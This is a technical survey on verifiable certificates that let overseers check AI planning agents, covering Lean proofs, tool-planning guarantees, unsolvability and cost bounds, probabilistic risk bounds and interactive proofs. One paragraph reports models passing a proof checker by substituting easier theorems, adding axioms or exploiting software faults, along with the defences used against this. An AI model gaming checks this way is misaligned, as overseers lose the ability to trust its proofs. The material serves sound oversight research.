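*GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly had GPT-4o modify Python planners and kept those that gave shorter plans. The resulting planners averaged 0.91 over eight domains on a score that rewards short plans, compared with 0.93 for the best classical planners. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025), model-written programs that choose actions directly were faster on simple problems, while those that only guide a search solved more of the complex ones.

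### Programs with proofs

Reading programs by hand doesn't scale, and it again requires the overseer to understand the agent's work. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (September 2026), Stein, Jain and colleagues had a model write the proofs as well. They used Lean, a programming language in which people can also write mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every proof.

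An ordinary program first translates the domain into Lean. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol then writes the generalised plan, and VAL checks the plan's output on six small tasks. Finally, the model has to prove that the plan produces a list of legal actions that reaches the goal for every starting state and goal that meet certain constraints. If Lean's kernel finds an error, the model tries again.

The user has to supply the constraints, which define the family of tasks. In Spanner, a worker walks along a one-way path from a shed to a gate with loose nuts. Each spanner works only once. The program picks up every spanner on the way and uses one on each nut. This can fail if there are too few spanners or if the path loops back on itself, so the constraints rule out both. The proof then covers any number of nuts and any length of path.

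GPT-5.6-Sol produced valid proofs for 12 of 13 domains. In seven, it wrote the whole proof at once and needed at most three corrections. In the other six, it first answered that a complete proof was too complex to write in one go. The researchers then asked for an outline and had the model fill in and repair the parts one by one, which worked in five of the six. The whole process took 9 to 54 minutes per domain.

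Transport, another delivery domain, was the exception. The program for it solved every task in the easy and medium test sets of the 2023 competition, so it may well be correct, but a strict overseer would still have to reject it.

The experiment shows more about writing proofs than about finding plans. The model started from strategies from the 2025 study, which the researchers had checked and, where necessary, revised. The researchers also supplied useful invariants, such as that every nut is always either loose or tightened. They left out one domain because models struggle to find generalised plans for it, and two others because it is hard to state which of their tasks are solvable. A proof needs that statement because no program can solve an unsolvable task.

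When a model repeatedly tries to satisfy a proof checker, the checker also needs safeguards against code that passes without proving the intended result. Stein and colleagues cite earlier reports of models getting such code past Lean. A model could replace the theorem with an easier one, assume an unproven statement as an axiom, or exploit a fault in the software around Lean's kernel. Stein and colleagues therefore reject code that changes how Lean reads later code, require the exact original theorem, inspect the list of axioms, and recheck the finished proof from scratch with a separate program.

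### Models that interpret and programs that plan

An overseer can also leave the planning to a classical planner and use the language model only to work out what the user wants. LLM+P, a 2023 system, has a model translate the problem into a formal planning language and then runs a planner on it. But if the model also writes the description of what actions do, a valid plan may still fail because that description is wrong.

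*Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, October 2026) avoids this for agents that use software tools. Its system, CGAP, builds the world model from the tools' documentation. An ordinary program turns each tool into an action. The precondition is that the tool's inputs are available, and the effect is that its outputs become available.

Suppose a user asks for the weather in Paris and Nice next Monday, and in Nice on Tuesday. The agent has one tool that finds a city's coordinates, one that turns "next Monday" into a date, and one that gives a forecast for a date and coordinates. CGAP handles the request as follows:

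1. A language model lists the three forecasts the user wants, and each becomes a goal.
2. A search program finds a shortest plan, which has five actions: one city lookup, one date conversion and three forecasts. The plan is this short because the world model records only that some coordinates are available, not which city they belong to.
3. A language model fills in the details. It can't write the inputs itself and has to point to a source for each one, such as a phrase in the user's message or an earlier tool's output. An ordinary program then copies or converts the value.
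4. After the Paris forecast, there is no source for Nice's coordinates, so the model proposes another lookup. The system accepts the extra call only if the rest of the plan remains valid. The same happens with Tuesday's date, which brings the total to seven calls.
5. After each forecast, fixed checks and a language model compare the result with the request. CGAP marks the goal as complete only if both accept it.

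Shrestha and colleagues prove three guarantees that hold whatever the language models propose:

- CGAP makes a call only if its preconditions hold in the world model.
- Every input comes from the user's message, an earlier successful call or a default set in advance, possibly after a fixed conversion.
- Every completed goal has its own successful call, which passed the checks in step 5.

None of this guarantees that the agent used the right coordinates. If the model cites Paris's coordinates for the Nice forecast, the call is still legal and the input still has a proper source. The comparison in step 5 should catch the mistake, but it relies on a language model that can be wrong. It also comes after the call, which is too late if the tool has, for example, cancelled the wrong order.

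CGAP did better than an ordinary agent that calls tools one at a time on all four sets of test tasks. The table gives scores in per cent for the weakest and strongest of the three models tested:

| Test | gpt-oss-20b, ordinary agent | gpt-oss-20b, CGAP | GPT-5 mini, ordinary agent | GPT-5 mini, CGAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox (phone functions) | 52.3 | 81.2 | 72.4 | 86.3 |
| ComplexFuncBench (travel services) | 47.6 | 58.0 | 60.8 | 66.0 |
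| BFCL multi-turn (long conversations) | 34.0 | 52.0 | 56.5 | 62.5 |
| τ²-bench retail (customer orders) | 47.4 | 61.4 | 64.9 | 73.7 |

Part of the ToolSandbox gain comes from rules the researchers wrote by hand, such as "sending a message requires mobile service." On tasks that depend on such rules, gpt-oss-20b scored 62.8 as an ordinary agent, 79.6 when it had the rules as notes, and 98.4 in CGAP.

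The researchers measured the search's contribution by replacing it with a language model and changing nothing else. With gpt-oss-20b, scores fell by 4.4 to 16.8 points. With GPT-5 mini, the difference was at most 4.8 points and was statistically clear only on ToolSandbox. The search may therefore improve the performance of stronger models only a little. The three guarantees still hold without the search because they come from the checks on each call, but only a complete search can establish that a request is impossible.

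### What an answer of "no plan" means

CGAP's search returns NOPLAN if it has examined every state that the tools can reach and none meets the goals. It returns LIMIT if it has examined 2,048 states without finding a plan and there are more to try, so a plan may still exist.

Shrestha and colleagues prove that after NOPLAN, no sequence of calls that passes CGAP's checks can complete the request. Every permitted sequence, including any extra calls for particular cities or dates, corresponds to a plan in the simplified world model, so if that model has no plan, there is no permitted sequence. An ordinary agent that gives up provides no such assurance, since it may have overlooked a plan.

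The result applies only to the tools as CGAP describes them. If one tool's output is called "latitude" and another's input is called "lat", CGAP treats them as unrelated unless somebody has listed them as the same. The search may then return NOPLAN even though the tools could do the job. The same can happen if the language model misreads the request and sets the wrong goals. Shrestha and colleagues haven't measured how often the search ends in NOPLAN rather than LIMIT, so it is unclear how useful the guarantee is in practice.

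In three of the four test sets, no action ever makes a fact false, so an overseer could confirm an answer of "no plan" without repeating the search. Suppose the weather agent has no tool for finding coordinates. The user's message supplies a city and a day, the date tool adds a date, and no other usable tool adds anything. The set {city, day, date} is a certificate that no plan exists. The checker confirms that the set contains everything available at the start, that any tool whose inputs are all in the set has all its outputs there too, and that the forecast tool needs something outside the set. "Nothing outside this set is available" is an inductive invariant, and checking it takes one pass through the list of tools, however many sequences of calls it rules out.

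## Certificates covering every possible outcome

Simulating one run can show that a plan succeeds, but it can't show that no run ends in disaster, that no plan reaches the goal, or that no cheaper plan exists. The weather agent's set {city, day, date} in the last section certified a claim of this wider kind.

A set of facts may not be enough when actions can also make facts false. Most planning tasks have such actions, so their certificates use sets of states instead.

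### A set that no action can leave

Suppose 20 switches are all off, each action flips two of them, and the goal is to have only switch 1 on. Each action changes the number of switches that are on by two or leaves it the same, so that number is always even. The goal requires exactly one switch to be on, so no sequence of actions can reach it. This argument covers all 524,288 states the agent can reach and plans of any length.

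Let S be the set of all states with an even number of switches on. S certifies that the task has no plan, because:

1. The starting state is in S.
2. No action leads from a state in S to a state outside S.
3. No goal state is in S.

*Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2017) introduced certificates of this kind to planning. Until then, nobody could independently check a planner's answer that a task has no plan. A competition for detecting unsolvable tasks had discouraged guessing by disqualifying a planner from a whole domain if it wrongly reported "no plan" for a task in it.

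The certificates are sound because "the state is in S" is an inductive invariant. They are also complete, because if a task has no plan, the set of all states the agent can reach from the start meets the three conditions.

The same kind of certificate proves safety if harmful states replace goal states. Suppose an agent has an account on a computer, and the overseer wants to be sure the agent can't delete a backup. Deleting the backup requires administrator rights, and no command available to the account grants them. Let S be the set of states where the backup exists and the agent has no administrator rights. The checker confirms that the agent starts in S and that every command it can run in S leaves it there. This covers everything the agent could do with those commands, so the overseer doesn't need to see a plan.

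If one command did grant administrator rights, the check would fail. The agent could then submit a policy that never uses that command, and the checker would test only the actions the policy takes. If an action has several possible outcomes, as when a robot arm may drop a block, every outcome has to stay in S.

### How to write the set down

A list of all the states in S would often be far too long, so the agent has to describe the set with a formula or something similar. The second condition is the hard one to check, because the checker must determine whether each action can lead from a state in S to a state outside it. If any logical formula may be used to describe S, this is a satisfiability problem and can be very hard.

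Eriksson and colleagues identify three forms that let a program check the certificate in time polynomial in the size of the task and the certificate:

- A binary decision diagram (BDD) tests the variables in a fixed order and merges branches that continue identically.
- A Horn formula is a list of rules such as "if a and b are true, then c is true" or "a and b are not both true".
- A 2-CNF formula is a list of conditions with at most two parts each, such as "the robot is not in room 1, or it is not in room 2".

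The BDD for the switches only has to track whether the number of switches on so far is even or odd, so it needs 39 tests. Horn and 2-CNF formulas can't express this set, and an unrestricted list of conditions on the 20 variables would need 524,288 entries. A BDD is a poor choice for other sets. For example, a list of pairs of facts that can't both be true is easy to write as a 2-CNF formula, but the equivalent BDD can be enormous.

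The agent can also describe S as a union of smaller sets. This makes the second condition harder to check, because an action may lead from one piece into several others. Eriksson and colleagues require that for each piece and action, the results fit into at most r pieces, where r is a small fixed number. With 100 pieces and r = 3, the checker may have to try 161,700 groups of three. An agent could make this search unnecessary by naming the right group each time, as the security robot earlier labelled its patrols.

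None of these forms gives every unsolvable task a short certificate. A program that uses polynomial memory to decide whether a plan exists can reverse its answer, so deciding whether no plan exists is also PSPACE-complete. The guess-and-check argument therefore applies here too, and unless NP equals PSPACE, some unsolvable tasks have no short certificate that can be checked quickly.

### Proofs about dead states

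Many planners use several methods to rule out states, and each method may need its own form of description. In that case, a certificate made of a single set described in one form doesn't work well. *A Proof System for Unsolvable Planning Tasks* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2018) solved this problem by splitting the argument into steps.

Their proofs establish that certain states are dead, meaning that no plan passes through them. A state can be dead because the agent can't reach it or because it doesn't lead to the goal. The system has eleven rules, including:

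- A part of a dead set is dead, and so is the union of two dead sets.
- If every action from S leads to S or to a dead set, and any goal states in S are dead, then S is dead.
- If the starting state is dead, the task has no plan.

Suppose an agent has to open a vault, and its only first actions are to throw the key into a river or to lock itself in a room for good. One part of the proof shows that all states with the vault closed and the key in the river are dead, because no action gets the key back. Another part shows the same for states where the vault is closed and the agent is locked in. The start isn't a goal state, and every action from it leads to one of these sets, so the start is dead and the task has no plan. The two parts can represent their sets of states differently, for example with a BDD for the river and a Horn formula for the room.

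Other rules work backwards. If every action that leads into S starts in S or in a dead set, and the starting state isn't in S, then S is dead because the agent can't get in.

The checker tests basic statements, such as "every action from S leads to S or R", against the planning task. For each remaining step, it checks that earlier lines supply what the step's rule requires. If a proof is wrong, the checker can therefore identify the step that fails.

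Eriksson and colleagues tested both kinds of certificate on 697 unsolvable tasks. The planner had 30 minutes per task and the checker had four hours. Most of the planners used A*, a search method that always continues from the state with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. The estimate comes from a heuristic, a quick calculation on a simplified version of the task. The table gives the number of tasks completed:

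| Planner | Solved without certificate | Single-set certificates written | of which confirmed | Dead-state proofs written | of which confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* that ignores the facts actions make false | 211 | 135 | 125 | 168 | 167 |
| A* that merges similar states | 230 | 200 | 163 | 191 | 184 |
| A* with two combined heuristics | 204 | not supported | | 199 | 195 |
| Search that learns from dead ends | 385 | not supported | | 386 | 383 |

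The checker ran out of time on almost all the proofs it could not confirm. In the most extreme case, the dead-state proof was 60 KiB and the single-set certificate was 19.2 GiB, more than 300,000 times as large. So the size of a certificate can depend far more on how the prover organises the argument than on the claim being proved.

In two domains, the checker initially rejected proofs from the planner in the last row. The researchers found that the program used a stronger heuristic than the one in its published description, and that the proofs left out facts the stronger heuristic relied on. Adding those facts fixed the proofs. The planner's answers may have been right all along, but nobody had noticed that the program differed from its published description.

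### Lower bounds on cost

A plan that reaches the goal may still waste money, time or fuel. To prove that no cheaper plan exists, the agent can supply a function h that gives a lower bound on the remaining cost from each state. The checker confirms two conditions:

- h is zero or less in every goal state.
- If an action with cost c leads from state s to state t, then h(s) ≤ c + h(t). In other words, h never falls by more than the action costs.

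For any plan with action costs c₁ to cₙ, applying the second condition once per action gives h(start) ≤ c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ + h(goal). Since h(goal) is at most zero, no plan costs less than h(start).

For the 64-variable binary counter, h can be the number of steps left, which served earlier as a ranking function that put an upper limit on the plan's length. It also gives a lower bound on the plan's cost, because each step reduces h by at most the cost of that step.

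*Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning* (Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson, 2023) compares two ways to produce such certificates automatically. The first gives the agent a budget slightly below the cost of its plan and proves that no plan fits within it. This can be very inefficient. Suppose 20 lights are off, and each action turns on one of them at a cost of 1. With a good heuristic, A* finds the 20-step plan after examining 20 states. But with a budget of 19, the same search must examine 1,048,555 states to rule out a plan, because the heuristic doesn't take the budget into account.

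Their second method works directly with costs. Suppose the agent can leave a state with an action that costs 6 or one that costs 4, and earlier steps have shown that the remaining cost is at least 2 after the first action and at least 5 after the second. Any plan from that state then costs at least 8, the smaller of 6 + 2 and 4 + 5. For the lights, a single function h, the number of lights still off, is enough.

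The second method made the planner about ten times slower on average. With the better of two heuristics, the planner solved 793 tasks when it did not have to produce certificates. It produced certificates for 652 of those tasks, and the checker confirmed 558 of the certificates within its time and memory limits. The checker found no false claims of optimality.

### Pseudo-Boolean proofs

Dold and colleagues combine the lower bound with a set that no action can leave. They treat the cost so far as part of the state and describe the set with pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are inequalities over variables that can be 0 or 1.

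For the lights, let x̄ᵢ be 1 if light i is off and 0 if it is on, and let c₀ to c₄ be the binary digits of the cost so far. One inequality then describes the whole set:

c₀ + 2c₁ + 4c₂ + 8c₃ + 16c₄ + x̄₁ + x̄₂ + … + x̄₂₀ ≥ 20

In words, the cost so far plus the number of lights still off is at least 20. The certificate contains this description and a proof of three lemmas:

- **Initial state lemma:** the inequality holds at the start, when the cost is 0 and 20 lights are off.
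- **Inductivity lemma:** every action preserves the inequality, because it adds 1 to the cost and turns on at most one light.
- **Goal lemma:** when no lights are off, the inequality can hold only if the cost is at least 20.

A plan validator such as VAL confirms separately that the agent's plan works and costs 20. Together, the two results prove that the plan is optimal.

The proofs use a system called cutting planes, in which a prover can add inequalities, multiply them by whole numbers, or divide them and round up. This can make proofs about quantities much shorter. Suppose a plan has to put 21 packages into 20 lockers that hold one package each. Adding up one inequality per package gives at least 21 packages in lockers, while adding up one per locker gives at most 20, which is a contradiction. *PBLean* (2026) points out that proofs of this fact in resolution, an older system that works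 with logical clauses instead of sums, grow exponentially with the number of packages. It also provides a way to check cutting-planes proofs inside Lean, the proof language from the last section.

A planner can write the certificate while it searches. Dold and colleagues show how to do this for A*. The planner records every state it has examined and the cost of reaching it. For each state left unexplored, the heuristic supplies a proof that no plan through that state would have a lower cost. The search determines the cost of the best plan only at the end, so the planner leaves placeholders in the proof and fills them in afterwards.

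According to their analysis, writing the proof slows the search only by a constant factor, but they ran no experiments. The certificate can still be long. If A* examines a billion states, the certificate contains at least a billion entries, even if a one-line argument would do.

The proof applies to the original planning task only if the task was translated correctly into inequalities. Dold and colleagues' checker verifies this translation, but the budget method that Mugdan and colleagues tested has no such check. *The Refutation Gap* (2026) describes a similar gap in proofs that a circuit is as small as possible. To save time, the researchers excluded some redundant candidates from the search. The solver's proof shows that none of the remaining candidates works, but it doesn't show that excluding the others was safe.

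*Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning* (Traytel, 2026) proves in Isabelle that a valid certificate of this kind always gives a correct lower bound. According to *Lower Bound Certificates Planning*, the page for this work in an online archive, Traytel used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash to formalise the part up to this result, steering them as they worked. Claude Fable 5 then formalised the rest, including the method for A*, with little interaction. Isabelle checks every step, so readers don't have to trust the models' reasoning, but they still have to check that the definitions match the paper.

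### What writing and checking a proof costs

Researchers in related fields have measured how much time pseudo-Boolean proofs take. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) reports results for a solver for MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many logical conditions as possible. Writing a proof increased the solving time by a median of 19%, but one instance in ten took more than 4.61 times as long. The paper describes proof checking as still too slow for practical use.

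*Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) reports similar results for another optimisation problem, choosing the cheapest collection of items that includes at least one from each of many groups. Writing the proof took a median of 10.7% extra time, but checking it took 588% of the solving time. The checks exposed nine false claims of optimality by the commercial solver Gurobi, on four instances, and four wrong results from an exact version of the solver SCIP.

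So a certificate can free the overseer from having to trust the solver even when it saves no computation. These proofs retrace the solver's search, including steps that turned out not to matter. According to both studies, better checking software should help.

One alternative is to submit only the invariant and let the checker find the proofs. Helmert and Schindler show that this makes the check coNP-complete, so the checker needs a SAT solver and may take a very long time in the worst case. They also show how to turn a planning task with a cost limit into a circuit. Each action becomes an input, each variable becomes a memory cell, and extra cells record the cost so far. The circuit reaches an unsafe state exactly when the task has a plan below the limit. A program can then convert a planning certificate's invariant into the kind of certificate that the Hardware Model Checking Competition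 uses.

Those hardware certificates leave out the proofs, and this worked well in the 2024 competition. Every check finished within a reasonable time, and most took only a fraction of the time the original program had needed. The checks also found 21 invalid certificates. Helmert and Schindler ask whether SAT solvers are now fast enough for planning certificates to leave out the proofs too. They haven't tested this, and hardware problems may be easier to check than planning tasks. Leaving out the proofs would make certificates shorter but checking times less predictable.

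### Bounding the risk when outcomes are random

Sometimes no action is completely safe. Suppose a walker starts ten steps from the edge of a cliff, and each step goes towards the edge with probability 1/3 and away from it with probability 2/3. An ordinary safety certificate is a set of states that includes the start but not the fall, and that no step can leave. No such set exists here, because the walker could take ten steps towards the edge in a row, but the agent can still certify that the risk of falling is small.

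The certificate is a function V that gives each state a number, zero or greater. It has to be at least 1 in every bad state, and in all other states it must not rise on average with the next step. For the walker, let V = (1/2)^i at distance i from the edge. At the edge, i is 0 and V is 1. At any greater distance, the average value after the next step is:

1/3 × (1/2)^(i−1) + 2/3 × (1/2)^(i+1) = (2/3 + 1/3) × (1/2)^i = (1/2)^i

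The average stays the same, so V meets both conditions. From distance 10, the walker's probability of ever falling is then at most V(10) = 1/1024, or about 0.1%.

To see why, imagine many walkers who start at distance 10, and anyone who falls stays at the bottom with V = 1. The average of V starts at 1/1024 and never rises. Each walker who has fallen contributes 1 to the average, and the others contribute at least 0, so the share who have fallen can't exceed 1/1024, however long they walk. Mathematicians call a function like V a supermartingale, and Jean Ville published this bound in 1939.

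Simulation would be a weaker check than the certificate, which covers walks of any length. If an overseer simulated 1,000 walkers, they would have to stop each simulation at some point, and there would be at least a 38% chance that none of the walkers fell.

The agent doesn't have to find the best function, and it can't get away with one that understates the risk:

| Function | Average after one step | Result of the check | Bound from distance 10 |
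|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6)^i | 0.956 times the current value | accepted | 0.6% |
| (0.5)^i | equal to the current value | accepted | 0.098% |
| (0.4)^i | 1.1 times the current value | rejected | none |

The bound depends heavily on the probabilities in the world model. If the walker really steps towards the edge 40% of the time, the risk from distance 10 is 1.7%, almost 18 times as high.

For some systems, the agent may find only a function V that rises slightly on average at each step. If the average rise is at most ε per step, the probability of reaching a bad state within N steps is at most V(start) + Nε. With V(start) = 0.001 and ε = 0.000001, the bound is 0.2% for 1,000 steps but 10.1% for 100,000.

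### When the agent can choose its actions

A Markov decision process is a world model in which an agent chooses actions whose outcomes have known probabilities. A function V can certify a risk bound for one policy if V doesn't rise on average under that policy's actions. If V doesn't rise on average under any available action, the bound applies to every policy, including that of an agent trying to cause harm.

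Such functions are also called fixed-point certificates. The true risk of a policy is a fixed point because the risk in each state equals the average risk after the next step. The checker only has to confirm an inequality in each state, without calculating the true risk. Any function that passes is at least as high as the true risk.

Proving that an agent will probably succeed takes more evidence. Suppose V is now the claimed probability of reaching the goal, and the checker confirms that V is at most 1 at the goal and does not fall on average with each step from any other state. If an agent waits forever in one of those other states, a certificate could set V = 1 there and pass the check, because the average stays at 1 even though the agent never reaches the goal.

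To rule this out, the prover can also give each state a non-negative whole number, much like a ranking function. From every non-goal state where V is above zero, at least one possible outcome must lower that number. In a model with finitely many states, the agent then can't stay in such states forever, so V is a lower bound on its chance of success. An agent that only waits can't meet this condition, but one that repeats an action with a 90% chance of success can, because success lowers the number.

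A certificate that lists V separately for each state grows with the number of states. This is manageable for a few million states, but 64 true-or-false variables give 2^64 states, so V has to be a formula, and the checker needs a way to test the inequality for many states at once. The checker should also calculate with exact fractions, because rounding errors could make it accept a function that rises slightly.

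### Certificates that a neural network computes

Robots and vehicles have positions and speeds that can take any value in a range, so no list can cover all their states. If a neural network controls such a system, it can be very hard to find V by hand. Researchers can instead train a second neural network to compute it:

1. They train the second network on sample states and penalise it wherever V breaks one of the conditions.
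2. A verifier checks the conditions for all states, including those between the samples.
3. If the verifier finds states where a condition fails, they add these to the training data and start again.

The overseer doesn't need to trust the training, because only the second step has to be sound. Testing more samples wouldn't make that step sound, because it can miss rare failures like those of the CartPole tree.

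A verifier can cover all states by dividing them into small cells and checking the centre of each. Suppose the system has one variable, each cell is 0.01 wide, and the verifier has calculated that the average change in V differs between any two states by at most 10 times the distance between them. Every point in a cell is within 0.005 of the centre, so the average change there is within 0.05 of the change at the centre. If V falls by at least 0.05 on average at the centre, it doesn't rise on average anywhere in the cell. With smaller cells, V doesn't have to fall as much at each centre, but the verifier has to check more cells.

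The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 cells per variable, two variables give 10,000 cells, four give 100 million, and eight give 10 quadrillion. A verifier that checked a million cells per second would need more than 300 years for eight variables. A verifier can save time by using large cells where the conditions hold easily and small ones elsewhere, but even large cells can be too numerous. A policy that controls a robot from a camera image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 input variables, and just cutting each variable's range in half would produce 2^10,000 cells.

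## Interactive and cryptographic proofs about long plans

Every certificate described so far is a document that the agent hands over once. The guess-and-check limit applies only to such documents. A checker that can ask the agent random questions can exceed that limit.

In an interactive proof, the prover and the checker exchange messages for a limited number of rounds. The checker runs in polynomial time and can draw random numbers, while the prover may have any amount of computing power. An honest prover must convince the checker of a true claim with a probability of at least 2/3, and no prover may convince it of a false claim with a probability above 1/3. Repeating the exchange makes these error probabilities as small as needed. IP is the class of all questions whose "yes" answers have interactive proofs.

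Researchers used to regard IP as only slightly larger than NP. Mittmann (2006), in *IP = PSPACE*, recounts how that changed within a month. On 27 November 1989, Noam Nisan emailed a few colleagues about a protocol with several provers. A single-prover version followed by 13 December. Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, used the new technique to give every problem in the polynomial hierarchy an interactive proof. On 26 December, Adi Shamir extended the result to all of PSPACE, and he published the proof in *IP = PSPACE* (1992). IP can't be larger than PSPACE, because a program with polynomial memory can work through all possible conversations and find the prover's best answers.

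Deciding whether a STRIPS task has a plan is in PSPACE, so for any task, an interactive proof can show that a plan exists or that none does.

### The sum-check protocol

The main tool is the sum-check protocol, which proves the sum of a polynomial's values. For example, a prover might claim that exactly three of the eight possible assignments make the formula "(x₁ or x₂) and not x₃" true.

The first step is to turn logic into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, "a and b" becomes ab, and "a or b" becomes a + b − ab. The formula becomes:

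g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)(1 − x₃)

This polynomial is 1 for each assignment that makes the formula true and 0 for the others, so its eight values should add up to 3. All calculations are modulo 101, so only the remainder after division by 101 counts.

As logic, x₁ = 5 has no meaning, but g still has a value there. The checker uses such values to test the prover. In each round, the prover sends a polynomial in one variable, X. The checker adds its values at 0 and 1, compares the result with the current claim, and then picks a random number, the challenge:

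| Round | Prover's message | Values at 0 and 1 | Challenge | New claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X + 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 5 | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| 2 | 5 − 4X | 5 + 1 = 6 | 7 | 5 − 28 = −23 |
| 3 | −23(1 − X) | −23 + 0 = −23 | 2 | −23 × (−1) = 23 |

For the first message, the prover replaces x₁ with X and adds up g over the four combinations of x₂ and x₃. For the second, it sets x₁ to 5, replaces x₂ with X and adds up the two cases for x₃. For the third, it sets x₁ to 5 and x₂ to 7 and replaces x₃ with X. At the end, the checker itself computes g(5, 7, 2) = (5 + 7 − 35)(1 − 2) = 23, which matches the last claim, so it accepts.

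### Why a false claim rarely survives

Suppose the prover claims a total of 4 instead. Its first message must be a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, so it can't send the correct one, X + 1. It might send 2X + 1. Two different straight lines meet at most once, and these two meet at X = 0, so the false polynomial gives the correct value only if the challenge is 0.

If the challenge is 5, the claim becomes 11 when it should be 6, so the prover has to defend another false claim. It could send 10 − 9X, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11. This polynomial agrees with the correct message only at X = 1, so after a challenge of 7, the claim is −53 when it should be −23. The prover can then send −53(1 − X), and a challenge of 2 makes the claim 53. The checker computes 23 and rejects.

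Each round gives the prover at most one lucky challenge out of 101, so over three rounds its chance of fooling the checker is at most 3/101, just under 3%. In general, two different polynomials of degree d or less agree at at most d points, so with n rounds and a prime modulus p, the chance is at most nd/p. With the prime modulus 2⁶¹ − 1 instead of 101, the chance in the example would be below one in 700 quadrillion.

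The checker must not reveal a challenge before it has the prover's message. If the prover knew the first challenge would be 5, it could send 24 + 57X. The values at 0 and 1 are 24 and 81, which add up to 105, or 4 modulo 101. At 5, the value is 309, or 6 modulo 101, which is the correct value. The prover could then answer every later challenge honestly, and the checker would accept the false total.

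The protocol can check the plan from an earlier section in which the agent announces "unsatisfiable" and then has to point to a false clause under every assignment. This plan works if the formula has 0 satisfying assignments. For a formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses, the prover sends 100 messages with at most 431 coefficients each. The modulus must be larger than 2¹⁰⁰ so that no nonzero number of satisfying assignments equals 0 modulo it. With the prime 2¹²⁷ − 1, the chance that the checker accepts a false claim is less than 10⁻³³, and the checker doesn't have to go through the 10³⁰ assignments.

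### Plans and games as quantified formulas

A plan with branches has to work whatever happens, so the claim that a good one exists alternates between "there is a choice" and "for every outcome". Suppose a repair agent must decide whether to bring a spare part (x) before it knows whether the old part is broken (y). The repair succeeds if "x or not y" is true, so the claim that a good plan exists is the quantified formula "there is an x such that, for every y, x or not y".

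As a polynomial, "x or not y" is 1 − y + xy. "For every y" means that both cases must work, so the checker multiplies the values at y = 0 and y = 1, which are 1 and x, to get x. "There is an x" means that at least one case must work, so the checker combines the values at x = 0 and x = 1 with the rule for "or", which gives 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. The claim is true because the agent can bring the part. In a game, the opponent's moves take the place of the outcomes.

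The protocol for quantified formulas works like sum-check, except that the checker multiplies the two values or combines them with "or" instead of adding them. Each multiplication can double a polynomial's degree, so after 20 of them the prover might have to send a million coefficients. Shamir avoided this by rewriting the formula. In a more recent method, the prover replaces x² with x, which doesn't change any value that matters for logic because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. The checker tests each replacement with another random challenge.

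A very long plan can also have a short formula. Mittmann shows how to write one with the halfway states from the proof that planning is in PSPACE. "B is reachable from A in at most N steps" could mean that there is a state Z such that Z is reachable from A, and B from Z, in N/2 steps each. But this uses two copies of the shorter statement, so the formula would double in size at every level. A better version needs only one copy:

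There is a Z such that, for every X and Y, if (X, Y) is (A, Z) or (Z, B), then Y is reachable from X in at most N/2 steps.

For the 64-variable binary counter, the formula has 64 levels that each introduce three states of 64 variables, for a total of 12,288 quantified variables. It covers 18 quintillion steps. To check a particular policy, the overseer replaces "some action leads from X to Y" at the lowest level with "the policy's action leads from X to Y". Even the rule "always take the applicable action with the lowest number" then has an interactive proof with short messages.

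### Wäldchen's proposal for certifying game plans

In *Arithmetic Reinforcement Learning and Certifiable Game Plans*, an outline for a research project, Wäldchen suggests using such protocols to oversee AI systems and asks whether a powerful, possibly adversarial reasoner could convince a human auditor that its plan is valid.

Real plans are harder to certify than theorems because their outcomes are uncertain and other intelligent agents, including the AI itself, can interfere. The AI may also have a better world model than the auditor, and it is unclear how far ahead the proof should look. Wäldchen sees a way to handle uncertainty and other agents, and sets the remaining two problems aside by assuming that everyone knows exactly how the environment works and that only events up to a fixed time matter.

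The proposal builds on a similarity between interactive proofs and reinforcement learning. A game-playing network often learns to estimate the value of a position, for instance 1 if the player can still force a win and 0 otherwise. Under the Bellman equation, a position where the player moves has the same value as the best position the player can reach from it. When two values a and b are each 0 or 1, the larger is a + b − ab, which is also the formula for "or". So the checker tests a relation that the network learns anyway, but also tests it at numbers such as 5 or 78, which don't correspond to any position. Wäldchen would train a network on tic-tac-toe, Connect Four or Hex and then extend it to answer the checker's questions.

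A network may have difficulty giving the exact answers the protocol requires. If the correct answer in modular arithmetic is 78, then 77 is as wrong as 12. If a network answers each question correctly 99% of the time and the protocol has 1,000 questions, an honest agent passes about once in 23,000 attempts. Such mistakes make the check incomplete, because it rejects honest agents, but not unsound. Wäldchen thinks modular arithmetic may leave some room to correct errors and asks whether the consistency conditions could be relaxed.

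Wäldchen has three ideas for the network and doesn't find any of them fully satisfactory:

- An ordinary network could output the coefficients, but it would have to learn to multiply polynomials.
- A network made only of squaring units would itself be a polynomial, but its degree would grow exponentially with the number of layers.
- Tensor networks, another type of model, can represent huge polynomials of limited degree, but they would depart from standard deep learning.

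Other open questions are how to include games of chance and whether the method would work for more complicated games. Debate, covered in the next section, also relies on questions and answers, but a person judges them.

### What an honest prover has to compute

Interactive proofs keep the checker's work small, but the honest prover may have an impossible amount to do. In sum-check, the obvious way to compute the first message is to add up the polynomial over half of all assignments, which is about 6 × 10²⁹ assignments for 100 variables. The 64-variable counter's quantified formula has 12,288 variables, and going through every combination of them would take a 3,700-digit number of steps, far more than the 18 quintillion needed to simulate the counter's plan.

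Some of this work is probably unavoidable, because the prover has to find out whether the claim is true, which seems to take exponential time for PSPACE-complete problems. The rest comes from the proof method. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017) point out in *Delegating Computation* that the honest provers in the original protocols need more than polynomial time even for problems that a program can solve with very little memory.

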